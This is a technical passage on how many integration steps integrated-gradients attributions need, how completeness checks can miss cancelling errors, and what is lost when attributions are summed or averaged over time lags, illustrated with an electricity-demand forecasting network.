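An operator who doubled the steps from 10 to 20 and saw no change might conclude that 0.70 was correct. More steps can even make the result worse, since 12 right-hand steps give 0.75. The error depends on where the kink falls between two points. For the right-hand rule, the error lies between zero and the jump size divided by m. The formula from the previous example gives only the average error over all possible kink positions. The midpoint and trapezoid rules halve the largest possible error, but doubling the steps no longer cuts their error by a factor of four.

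Gauss–Legendre loses its advantage too. Liu notes that its error shrinks only as a power of the number of points when the integrand is not smooth. With 50 points, it is slightly less accurate here than the right-hand rule.

Captum uses Gauss–Legendre by default, and its documentation describes it as the fastest of its rules to converge. The documentation's first example is a small ReLU network with an error of only 0.000012, but that network is unusually easy. Its output is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), so with input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the slope jumps at α = 0.5. Gauss–Legendre points are symmetric about the middle of the path, so an even number of them puts exactly half the weight on each side of the jump. In another example on the same page, the slope jumps at α = 1/3. The exact attributions are 3.3333 and −1.3333, and Captum returns 3.3428 and −1.3371 with 100 points. The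 sum of Captum's attributions is off by 0.0057, which is almost 500 times the error in the first example but only 0.3% of the output.

A path through a real ReLU network crosses many kinks, most of them small, and the errors they cause partly cancel. The integration error should therefore be smaller than for a single ReLU but larger than for a smooth function.

### Computing the integral exactly

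For a piecewise-linear network, such as one made of linear layers and ReLUs, no approximation is necessary. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds every kink on the path and works as follows:

1. Compute the input z of each ReLU in the first layer at both ends of the path. As α increases, z moves in a straight line from z(0) to z(1). If the signs differ, it crosses zero at α = −z(0)/(z(1) − z(0)).
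2. Cut the path at all these crossings. Within each piece, no first-layer unit switches, so the inputs of the next layer also move in straight lines.
3. Find the crossings of the next layer within each piece, cut again, and continue to the last layer.
4. The gradient is now constant within each piece. Compute it once per piece, at the midpoint, and weight it by the length of the piece.

For ReLU(x − 0.33), the algorithm cuts the path once, at 0.33. The two pieces have slopes of 0 and 1 and lengths of 0.33 and 0.67, so one gradient from each gives the exact answer.

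Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error in the usual approximation. They tested three networks that classify small photographs into ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. For each test image, they used enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately to the output difference, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. The individual attributions still had mean relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45% for the three networks.

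Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. For an LSTM that translates English into German, they used 100 to 1,000 because the network was highly nonlinear. Their suggested check compares only the sum of the attributions with the output difference, so it can miss errors of opposite sign, which can cancel. The 25 to 45% figure refers to the attributions themselves, not their sum.

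In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted how many steps it took to bring the attributions within 5% of the exact values. Because some step counts gave an accurate result by luck, they required the error to stay below 5% for up to five more steps.

| Network | Gradients for the exact result | Left-hand | Right-hand | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
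| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they somewhat understate the number of steps needed. They still fall within the range of 20 to 300, which suggests that the old advice was reasonable about the number of steps but relied on too weak a check. The trapezoid rule needed 17 to 39% fewer steps than the left-hand rule, a modest gain, as expected for a function with kinks. For some images in each network, the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the other two rules.

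Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend running the exact calculation on a test set and using the results to choose the number of steps for later explanations. This should be practical for many small forecasters. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, the first layer divides the path into at most 65 pieces, and the second divides each of those into at most 65. The exact calculation therefore needs at most 4,225 gradients, and usually far fewer because most units never switch on or off along the path.

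Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) later included the algorithm in a tool called *SyReNN*, which they say can handle layers including max pooling, leaky ReLUs and convolutions. It can't handle LSTMs, because tanh and the sigmoid are curved rather than piecewise linear. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that attention and layer normalisation rule out many other networks. Instance normalisation also breaks the piecewise-linear form.

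### Placing the points where they matter

Putting more points where the network's output changes can also reduce the error. Bhat and Raychowdhury noticed that InceptionV3, an image classifier, often reaches most of its final confidence early on the path from a black image to the input. In one case, its probability for the correct class was 0.83 at α = 0.25 and 0.89 at the end. Their method divides the path into a few equal intervals, runs the network once at each boundary, and gives each interval a share of the steps proportional to the square root of the change in output. Without the square root, intervals with little change would get almost no steps.

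This method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing to bring the error in the sum below 0.02, and 3.6 times fewer to bring it below 0.005. The extra runs at the boundaries took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse, again because some intervals got too few steps.

The change in output is a less reliable guide to where steps are needed when the output is a forecast. A linear model's forecast may change a great deal along the path, but one step is enough. If a forecast rises by 300 megawatts and falls back by the same amount within one interval, the method measures no change and puts hardly any points there.

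Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, chooses integration points based on how fast the gradient changes, which determines the error. They computed 128 evenly spaced gradients for each of 200 images, again on InceptionV3. From these they estimated the gradient's average rate of change at each position on the path, and chose the points that minimise an upper bound on the left-hand rule's error. They reuse these points for every later image. The table gives the mean relative error in the sum of the attributions.

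| Points | Evenly spaced | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Doubling the number of evenly spaced points roughly halves the error, as expected for the right-hand rule. On this network, the error is still above 5% with 128 points. RiemannOpt helps most when there are few points and hardly at all at 128. Swain and Singhi report a fourfold reduction in computation, but that figure comes from a variant of integrated gradients whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image. For ordinary integrated gradients, 16 optimised points are slightly less accurate than 32 evenly spaced ones, so RiemannOpt reduces computation by at most about half.

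The preparation takes 200 × 128 = 25,600 gradients. If it saves 16 gradients per explanation, it saves as many as it used after 1,600 explanations, or 67 days for an operator who explains 24 hourly forecasts a day. It also relies on the gradient changing at about the same place on every path. That is plausible for photographs that start from black and become recognisable at α ≈ 0.1, but less so when the baseline is last week's demand. Changing to the midpoint or trapezoid rule needs no preparation and is worth trying first.

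### Step counts in practice

Singhi and Kumari (2024) remark in *Strengthening Interpretability* that most earlier work overlooked the number of steps. In studies that have tested it, the number needed depends on the network and on what the researchers want from the attributions.

Attribution rankings stabilize after relatively few steps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) attributes the outputs of image classifiers to concepts such as stripes, and compares results at 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps with those at 300. Even at 20 steps, the rank correlation with the 300-step result was above 0.998. Hesse and colleagues compared attribution values, rather than rankings, with those at 300 steps in tests on AlexNet, an older image classifier, and chose 128 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image network's output among the routes through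 its layers, using 8 to 512 steps. At 64 steps, the error in a route's contribution was at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

Language models usually need more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen.

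Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, show that attribution values can still be off when their ranking already looks settled. They used expected gradients to explain the uncertainty of a language-model classifier. The error of this method falls with the square root of the number of random draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. When they increased the number of draws for four test prompts, the ranking of the words barely changed (median correlation 0.995), but the attributions differed by 16%. They then switched to full integrals with separate points for each baseline, using 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for five of them. A few dozen steps may therefore be enough to rank the lags in a forecast, but a claim that temperature added 40 megawatts requires checking the values themselves.

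Such tests are very rare for forecasting networks. *GNN-VIEW* provides one, for a graph-based weather model that forecasts six hours ahead. It compares the attributions at m steps with those at 2m and finds them stable from 4 steps onwards. It recommends 8 steps, and with 64 the attributions account for 99.99% of the output difference. One likely reason for such low step counts is that the weather changes little in six hours, so the forecast may be nearly linear in the latest observations. The temperature forecast it examines, for instance, depends mostly on the temperature six hours earlier. A forecast of electricity demand a day ahead could need many more steps. No published study seems to have compared the summation rules on a forecasting network.

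*Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) uses a network that detects events in solar wind measurements, a task close to forecasting. It uses 128 integration steps and reports a mean error of less than 0.01 in the sum of the attributions, but does not compare step counts.

*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), which explains a model of how cells respond to interventions, uses a good procedure. It starts with 16 and 32 Gauss–Legendre points and keeps doubling, up to 128, until the total absolute change in the attributions is no more than about 0.1% of their total absolute size. Three of the four cases it lists needed 32 points and one needed 64. Because the rule adds up absolute changes, positive and negative errors cannot cancel. The grid operator could instead set the tolerance in megawatts and stop, for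 example, when no attribution changes by more than 5 MW. With a ReLU network, it is safer to compare step counts that are not multiples of each other, because the results for 10 and 20 steps can agree by accident, as they did for ReLU(x − 0.33).

### What the steps cost

Each step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Bhat and Raychowdhury estimate that integrated gradients is 50 to 1,000 times slower than making the prediction. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) confirms this for a text classifier, where the time per sample rose from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds over the range of step counts tested.

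One backward pass computes the gradient of one output with respect to every input, so the amount of computation depends more on the number of target outputs than on the number of inputs. With 50 steps, explaining all 24 hourly forecasts takes 1,200 backward passes, but the 50 forward passes can be shared because the windows on the path are the same for every hour. The windows are also independent of each other, so software can process them as a batch, and 50 windows of 48 numbers are a very small batch for a modern processor.

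Recurrent networks are slower because they must process the lags in order. One explanation in *NeuralHydrology* uses 1,000 integration steps over 365 days of input, which requires 365,000 hidden-state updates and backpropagation through all of them.

The inflation study, *HMM-LSTM Fusion Model for Economic Forecasting*, computed integrated gradients for a single split of the data but found that they took too much computation to repeat in cross-validation, where the network is trained and tested on five successive periods. The data cover only about 650 months. With roughly 200 test months and 50 steps, explaining one output takes about 10,000 gradients, which should be manageable for a small network if the software processes them in batches. If the slopes change as smoothly as in the tanh example, 10 midpoint steps would be more accurate than 50 right-hand steps and would need a fifth as many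 gradients.

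## What does the completeness check show, and what does it miss?

Exact attributions add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the baseline forecast, so any excess or shortfall in the computed ones is an error. Checking for one takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the actual window to get F(X).
2. Run it on the baseline to get F(X′).
3. Add up all the attributions, keeping their signs.
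4. Subtract F(X) − F(X′) from the sum.

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the amount by which the forecast differs from the baseline forecast. If the forecast for 18:00 is 600 megawatts above the baseline forecast and the attributions add up to 612, the gap is 12 megawatts, or 2% of the forecast difference.

The gap in megawatts is often more useful than the percentage. The 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind would allow a gap of 30 megawatts here. That hardly matters for an attribution of 250 megawatts to demand at lag 1, but it is three quarters of an attribution of 40 megawatts to the temperature at noon. The smallest attribution the operator wants to report is a better guide to the tolerance than a fixed percentage.

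Each target output needs its own completeness check. By linearity, the gap for the day's total is the sum of the 24 hourly gaps, so a gap of 20 megawatts at 8:00 and one of −20 megawatts at 20:00 would cancel in the total.

### When the two forecasts nearly coincide

The relative gap divides by the output difference, which may be close to zero on an ordinary day. The table gives three invented windows.

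| Window | Output difference (MW) | Sum of attributions (MW) | Gap (MW) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 600 | 612 | 12 | 2% |
| Mild evening | −240 | −246 | −6 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary evening | 4 | 13 | 9 | 225% |

The third explanation is numerically no worse than the first, but its percentage is enormous and raises the average of the three to 76.5%.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in two ways in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which tests a variant of the method whose attributions follow known causal links among the inputs. On synthetic data, they divide the total absolute gap by the total absolute output difference, a ratio forecasters call the weighted absolute percentage error. For the three evenings, this ratio is 27/844, or 3.2%. On two gene-expression datasets, where output differences near zero are more common, they report only the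 absolute gap.

A pooled ratio can be small even when one explanation among many is bad, so the largest single gap is also worth reporting. For a single window, the gap can also be divided by the sum of the absolute attributions. If demand added 300 megawatts to the forecast on the ordinary evening and temperature removed 287, that sum is 587 megawatts, and the gap of 9 is 1.5% of it.

### Captum's convergence delta

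Captum can return the completeness gap, labeled the convergence delta, as one number per window. This option is off by default. The other defaults are 50 Gauss–Legendre points and a baseline of zeros, so a user who changes nothing gets attributions computed with those settings and no check.

Captum computes the delta by running the network again at both ends of the path, with the same target output, and subtracting the difference between the two outputs from the signed sum of the attributions. It gives no percentage or threshold. The delta is in the units of the network's output, so if demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 gigawatts, a delta of 0.01 in standardised units is 15 megawatts.

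If the user has told Captum to leave out the factor xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ and return average slopes, it still computes a delta, but the delta is meaningless. For the two-lag forecaster f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the average slopes of 3.5 and 1 are exact, but they add up to 4.5 while the output difference is 10, so the delta is −5.5.

### One error for 48 integrals

The gap has a simple relation to the integration error. Let g(α) again be the forecast at point α on the path, and let αₖ and wₖ be the positions and weights of the integration steps. Adding up the computed attributions gives

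Σᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F(X′ + αₖ(X − X′))/∂xᵢⱼ

The order of the two sums does not matter. Taking the sum over cells first gives, at each point αₖ, the slopes times the changes in the inputs, which by the chain rule is g′(αₖ). The output difference is g(1) − g(0), the exact integral of g′. Therefore

gap = Σₖ wₖ g′(αₖ) − ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

The gap therefore equals the numerical error in integrating the forecast's rate of change along the path. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this for the right-hand rule in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The derivation above holds for any choice of points and weights.

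The operator's explanation contains 48 integrals, one for each cell, and the gap is the sum of their errors. A large gap therefore shows that at least one attribution is wrong. If the gap is 96 megawatts, at least one must be wrong by 2 megawatts or more. The attributions can also be wrong when the gap is small, because positive and negative errors may have cancelled.

Feng and colleagues avoid this weakness by building a graph network entirely from polynomials. The slope for each input is then a polynomial along the path, of degree at most 15 in their experiments, which eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate exactly. With eight points, the gap fell to the level of rounding error. The limit on the degree guarantees the individual attributions because it applies to every input separately, whereas the small gap alone would not guarantee them. Forecasters with ReLUs, attention or instance normalisation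 have no such limit.

### Errors that cancel

For f = x₁² − x₂², with the window (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the slopes along the path are 2α and −2α. These average 1 and −1, so the exact attributions are 1 and −1. The output is zero at both the baseline and the window.

With the right-hand rule and five steps, the average of 2α over the points 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is 1.2, while the exact integral is 1. Both attributions are therefore 20% too large, but the completeness gap is still zero.

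| Right-hand steps | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.02 | −1.02 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Even a single step, which doubles both attributions, passes the check perfectly.

Integration errors could easily cancel in a demand forecast too. A network that extrapolates the recent trend responds positively to demand at lag 1 and negatively to demand at lag 2. Demand is similar in neighbouring hours, so the integration errors for the two lags may be similar in size and opposite in sign. Cancellation also explains how Sotoudeh and Thakur could find large errors in individual attributions whose sums were approximately right.

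### Doubling the number of steps

The usual remedy is to repeat the calculation with twice as many steps and compare the attributions one by one. For f = x₁² − x₂², going from 5 to 10 steps changes them from 1.2 and −1.2 to 1.1 and −1.1. The change of 0.1 in each shows that they had not converged at 5 steps.

When the slopes vary smoothly, the change in the result after doubling the number of steps also indicates how much error remains. With the right-hand rule, the remaining error is about as large as the change, and here it is exactly 0.1. With the midpoint and trapezoid rules, it is about a third of the change. Subtracting the estimated error from the right-hand result gives 2 × 1.1 − 1.2 = 1, which is the exact answer here.

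This reasoning fails at kinks. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 0.33), the right-hand rule gave 0.70 instead of 0.67 with both 10 and 20 steps. The estimate did not change when the steps doubled, even though the completeness gap was 0.03, or 4.5% of the output difference.

| Function and steps | Largest change on doubling | Gap after doubling | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂², 5 to 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
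| ReLU(x − 0.33), 10 to 20 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ReLU(x₁ − 0.33) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.33), 10 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the first two rows, each check detects an error that the other misses. In the last row, with window (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both checks miss the error. The attributions are 0.70 and −0.70 at both step counts and add up to the correct total of zero, but both values are wrong. A third run with 12 steps gives 0.75 and −0.75, which reveals the error, though no finite set of runs can rule out every such coincidence.

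### Both checks on trained networks

Few studies report both checks. *GNN-VIEW* reports them for its six-hour weather forecasts, which have about 4.8 million input values. It uses 50 randomly chosen target outputs and 50 with the largest forecast errors. It takes at most 10 of the high-error outputs from any family of variables, because the largest errors often occur in one variable, vertical wind high in the atmosphere.

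With four integration steps, the attributions for the high-error targets recovered a median of 96% of the output difference. This percentage varied considerably between targets, and the gap sometimes exceeded 5%. The tool still uses four steps by default because this keeps it fast and because doubling the steps hardly changed the attributions, as measured by the correlation between the two attribution maps.

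The tool's developers also examined two forecasts made as Hurricane Laura moved inland in August 2020. With four integration steps, the attributions recovered 99.4% of the output difference for temperature and 98.8% for rainfall. Compared with the 64-step results, a few rainfall attributions differed slightly in size, and two neighbouring inputs swapped places in the temperature ranking.

These results are reassuring for that model, but correlation is a weak way to compare attributions because it does not change when every attribution grows or shrinks by the same factor. The pairs (1.2, −1.2) and (1.1, −1.1) have a correlation of exactly 1, so a doubling test based on correlation would miss the cancelling errors in x₁² − x₂². An operator who wants to quote attributions in megawatts should compare them in megawatts, for example by reporting the largest change in any attribution.

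*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* divides the effect of one neuron in a digit classifier among 16,384 routes through the later layers and compares their individual contributions, using 1,012 images of the digit 3. The completeness gap was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 integration steps, but the ranking of the routes took more steps to settle. The lists of the 10, 100 and 1,000 largest contributions needed 64 steps to agree at least 90% with the 512-step lists on the vast majority of images.

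With 8 steps, every route's contribution was exactly zero for 179 images, and the comparison leaves these images out at that step count. With 16 steps, the number fell to 38. The neuron was probably active on only a short part of the path, between the integration points. A forecaster with a unit that responds only in a narrow range of temperatures could produce false zeros in the same way.

In the same paper, the gap varied between outputs of one network, a larger image classifier with attention layers. With 512 steps, the gap was 0.05% of the output difference for pictures of mailbags and 1.1% for convertibles. A step count that is large enough for one forecast horizon or season may therefore be too small for another.

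### Gaps that more steps do not close

Plotting the gap against the number of steps helps to find its cause. Michiels and colleagues found that the gap for their causal method roughly halved each time they doubled the number of steps, as expected from integration error. If the gap levels off or varies from run to run, the cause is usually in the code.

The completeness error varies randomly if dropout is active. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on every run, and is meant only for training. More integration steps average out its effect on the attributions, but F(X) and F(X′) still come from one random run each. Recurrent forecasters are especially prone to this problem because, on a graphics processor, the standard routines for LSTMs compute gradients only when the network is in training mode, which also turns dropout on. This happened to the person who posted *Selectively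 disable LSTM dropout* on the PyTorch forum. Captum's *FAQ* recommends disabling those routines instead. A reply on the forum suggests setting dropout to zero after switching to training mode.

A mismatch between the two ends of the path produces a gap that more steps won't remove. Suppose an operator explains the forecast for 18:00, when the network expects the day's peak of 9.5 gigawatts. The baseline forecast for 18:00 is 8.6, so the attributions add up to 0.9. But the baseline day peaks at noon, at 8.9 gigawatts. If the operator's code subtracts one day's peak from the other's, it gets 0.6 instead of 0.9, a gap of 0.3 gigawatts. A similar gap appears if the weather forecast is held fixed along the path but changes between the two runs being compared. Captum's built-in delta avoids both mistakes because it uses the same target and the same fixed inputs at both ends.

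Jumps in the forecast also leave a constant gap, since Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness only for continuous functions. If the forecasting code adds 200 megawatts whenever the temperature falls below freezing, that rule doesn't affect the gradient. On a path that crosses the threshold once, from above, the attributions will add up to 200 megawatts less than the change in the forecast.

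Sometimes the forecast is smooth but the code computes the wrong gradient. *Detach() for this specific case*, another question on the PyTorch forum, concerns code that subtracts a mean while treating it as a constant. Suppose f is the first of two values minus their mean, the window is (3, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the correct slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. If the code detaches the mean, the slopes become 1 and 0 and the attributions become 3 and 0. These sum to 3, leaving a gap of 2 however many steps are used. An operator who uses Unit8's normalisation layer should expect a similar gap.

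Methods that reweight the path, such as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, produce this gap by design. For them, the check should compare the sum of the attributions with the total that the weights imply, which was 6 rather than 10 for the two-lag forecaster.

Rounding limits how small the completeness gap can get, but this is usually harmless. In Captum's introductory example, the deltas are smaller than a millionth. Michiels and colleagues applied ordinary integrated gradients to linear models and found gaps of less than a ten-millionth of the output difference. However, some large pretrained models run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, its numbers are 1/128 apart. If demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 gigawatts, a standardized forecast in that range can change only in steps of about 12 megawatts. Running the explanation in 32-bit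 arithmetic removes the problem.

Two quick tests separate most of these causes. The first uses the actual window as its own baseline. Every attribution and the correct output difference are then zero, so any gap suggests randomness or a mismatch between the two ends of the path. If that test passes, the operator can raise and lower one input slightly and compare the change in the forecast with the gradient. A disagreement suggests that some quantity was detached from the gradient computation.

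### Any baseline can pass

The proof of completeness holds for any baseline. A day without electricity, last week's window and random noise all give attributions that add up correctly, each to a different total. A small gap is not a reason to prefer a baseline either. Baselines close to the actual window often have small gaps simply because the slopes have little room to change.

Two complete explanations can even differ in the sign of an attribution. The digit-classifier study replaced its black baseline with a grey one and with the average image. The largest contributions mostly kept their signs, but on a few images nearly all of them changed sign because the neuron's activity on the image lay between its activity on the two baselines.

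Michiels and colleagues make a related observation about their causal method. Its attributions add up correctly whatever causal graph the user supplies, so the completeness check cannot detect a wrong graph.

The completeness check is most misleading when the model uses instance normalisation and the baseline is constant. One integration step is then exact, so the gap is zero and doubling the steps changes nothing. But the attributions to temperature sum to zero, however much the cold raised the forecast.

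## What is lost when attributions are averaged over lags?

An explanation of the grid operator's forecast for 18:00 contains 24 attributions for demand and 24 for temperature. Most readers want one number for each feature. There are three common ways to get it from a feature's attributions A₁ to A_L:

- the sum, A₁ + … + A_L
- the signed mean, which is the sum divided by L
- the absolute mean, (|A₁| + … + |A_L|)/L, which drops the signs before averaging

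Only summing the attributions over lags preserves completeness. If the demand attributions sum to 450 megawatts and the temperature attributions to 150, they account for the full 600 megawatts by which the forecast exceeds the baseline forecast. The signed means over 24 lags are 18.75 and 6.25 megawatts, and the operator cannot check their total of 25 megawatts against any forecast.

The sum of a feature's attributions over its lags is also exactly the attribution the feature would get if its whole history counted as one input. This follows from the chain rule, because all the lags move along the path together. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues point out that adding up the Shapley values of a feature's lags does not give the Shapley value of the feature as a whole.

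### A network that responds to change

Suppose a forecaster computes f = 4·(lag 1) − 3·(lag 2), and the baseline is zero. For the input (1.0, 0.9), the attributions are 4.0 and −2.7.

| Input (lag 1, lag 2) | Attributions | Sum | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (1.0, 0.9) | 4.0, −2.7 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 3.35 |
| Flat (0.95, 0.95) | 3.8, −2.85 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 3.325 |
| Falling (0.9, 1.0) | 3.6, −3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

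The formula equals lag 1 plus three times the change from lag 2 to lag 1, so the network extrapolates the latest movement. None of the three summaries shows this. The signed mean of 0.65 suggests a mild positive response to each lag, although a higher value at lag 2 lowers the forecast. The absolute mean falls by only 1.5% between the first row and the last, while the forecast falls by more than half. The sum changes with the forecast, but a network that only multiplied lag 1 by 1.3 would have the same sum in the first row.

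Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, here 4.0 and −2.7, shows that large effects cancelled. An operator who already suspects that the model responds to change can also treat lag 1 as lag 2 plus a change. The path stays straight, so the calculation needs only the average slopes s₁ and s₂. The level gets (s₁ + s₂) times the difference between lag 2 and its baseline value, which is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The change gets s₁ times the difference between the actual and baseline changes, which is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The total is still 1.3. Taking lag 1 as the level instead gives 1.0 for the level and 0.3 for the change, so the split depends somewhat on the definition.

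Cancellation can also be total: with instance normalisation and a constant baseline, every covariate's attributions sum to zero.

### Longer windows

Suppose the demand attributions over 24 lags sum to 360 megawatts, so their signed mean is 15 megawatts. The operator then lengthens the window to 168 lags, and the retrained network does not use the 144 new ones. The sum is still 360, but the signed mean falls to about 2.1, and the absolute mean also falls to a seventh of its old value. Anyone comparing the means would think that past demand had lost most of its influence.

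Within one network, dividing by the number of lags, L, does not change the ranking of features if they all have the same L. In the forecasts that Zhao and colleagues explain, each feature has 24 lags, so they can safely average absolute scores over lags. But the airline forecaster in Nixtla's tutorial takes 24 past passenger numbers and only one label for the airline. If the passenger numbers contributed 12 in total and the label contributed 1, the signed means would be 0.5 and 1, and the label would appear to matter more.

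A trained network's forecast usually depends at least slightly on every lag. If each of the 144 extra lags gets an attribution of 2 megawatts with a random sign, the sum typically shifts by only about 24 megawatts because most of the noise cancels, but the total of the absolute values rises by 288 megawatts. Features with many lags therefore tend to rank too high when compared by absolute totals and too low when compared by means.

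Dividing by length is correct in the opposite case, when a group's score is split among its individual lags. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) scores whole segments of a series and then spreads each score over the time steps in the segment. Dividing by the segment's length makes the time steps' scores add up to the segment's score. This division improved the explanations on most datasets when the segments had unequal lengths, and made practically no difference when the lengths were equal.

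### Neighbouring lags that carry the same information

A slowly moving series has almost the same value at lag 2 as at lag 1, so the training loss barely depends on which of the two a model uses. The table compares three linear forecasters on the input (1.00, 0.99) with a baseline of zero.

| Weights | Forecast | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 1.03 | 4 | −2.97 | 3.485 |
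| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The forecasts differ by at most 3.5%, but lag 1's attribution varies by a factor of eight and lag 2's changes sign. A plot of attributions against lags therefore describes only one trained network, and retraining with another random seed may give a different plot and equally good forecasts. Lag 1 ranks first in every row despite this variation, so a stable ranking does not imply stable attributions.

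The less a series moves in one step, the more freely training can settle on either of the first two forecasters. If neighbouring values of a standardised series have correlation ρ, the change between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). The two forecasts differ by three times that change. With ρ = 0.9999, the difference is typically 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be lost in the noise. With ρ = 0.95, it is 0.95 standard deviations, and any reasonable training set would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. The problem should therefore be worse for readings taken every minute than for hourly ones.

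Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured this effect on maps, where neighbouring grid cells are analogous to neighbouring lags. They generated synthetic sea temperatures for 460 cells and a target to which each cell made a known contribution. They trained 360 networks, using nine strengths of correlation and four sizes of training set, with ten random initialisations for each combination. Stronger correlation made the agreement between the attributions and the known contributions much more variable, without reducing its average. With a million training samples, the agreement was consistently high at every strength of correlation.

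The variation could have come from the explanation methods, Input×Gradient and SHAP, so Krell and colleagues tested how well each network's attributions predicted its response to altered inputs. The predictions were about equally accurate at every strength of correlation. Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that the attributions described them more or less correctly.

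### Explaining the network or explaining demand

One can reply that differences between networks are acceptable, because someone who asks why this network made this forecast should get this network's attributions. In practice, the networks also respond differently to input errors. If a faulty meter reads 0.1 too high at lag 2, the forecast falls by 0.3 with weights (4, −3), stays the same with (1, 0) and rises by 0.05 with (0.5, 0.5).

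The reply is right about explanations of a forecast, but it doesn't justify the claim that "demand two hours ago lowers demand now", because the other two networks fit the data about as well and don't support that claim.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients. The proof is that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any single ranking of that pair contradicts one of them, so the only way to avoid a contradiction is to declare a tie.

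They also show that when features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely after retraining. Lags are not quite interchangeable, because the latest reading usually contains information the previous one lacks. Lags 1 and 2 should therefore switch order less than half the time, though lags 14 and 15 may come close to half.

### Adding up neighbouring lags

In the table of three forecasters, the attributions to the two lags disagree but their sums nearly match, so grouping adjacent lags and reporting each group's sum removes much of the arbitrariness. Krell and colleagues likewise found that summing the scores on their maps in two-by-two blocks of cells substantially improved the agreement with the known contributions, and worked as well as applying SHAP to whole blocks.

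The evidence is weaker for forecasters. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) forecast a week of German electricity load or prices from the week before. They trained a Transformer five times and measured how much feature importance varied between runs. With one SHAP method that scores inputs individually, the standard deviation was 0.75 percentage points for load and 0.85 for prices. Grouping past values into seven daily windows reduced these figures to 0.40 and 0.73. But another method without windows gave 0.50 and 0.83, so grouping explains only part of the reduction.

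Grouping may also make an explanation less dependent on the choice of reference data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which scores groups of related features over segments of time, changed the reference set ten times for one sample from each of four datasets. Its attributions were consistently similar, while those of a standard SHAP method varied the most.

Grouping lags into blocks hides cancellation within each block. If a six-hour block contains both lags of the (4, −3) network, their attributions sum to 1.03, which hides the network's response to change. If the boundary falls between the two lags, one block has an attribution of 4 and the next has −2.97. Krell and colleagues recall an earlier study in which different groupings led to completely opposite descriptions of the same coastal fog forecasting network. Trying at least two block lengths and shifting the boundaries is therefore worthwhile.

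### Training the network several times

Retraining a network with different seeds shows which parts of its lag profile are arbitrary. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) does this and keeps a lag's coefficient only if the absolute value of its mean across runs exceeds 1.95 standard deviations.

This rule rejects both lags when applied to the attributions of the three forecasting networks. Lag 1 has a mean of 1.83 and a standard deviation of 1.89, and lag 2 has a mean of −0.83 and a standard deviation of 1.87. Their sum passes easily, with a mean of 1.008 and a standard deviation of 0.019. Recent demand raises the forecast by about 1 in all three networks, but the way that amount is divided between the two hours differs from network to network.

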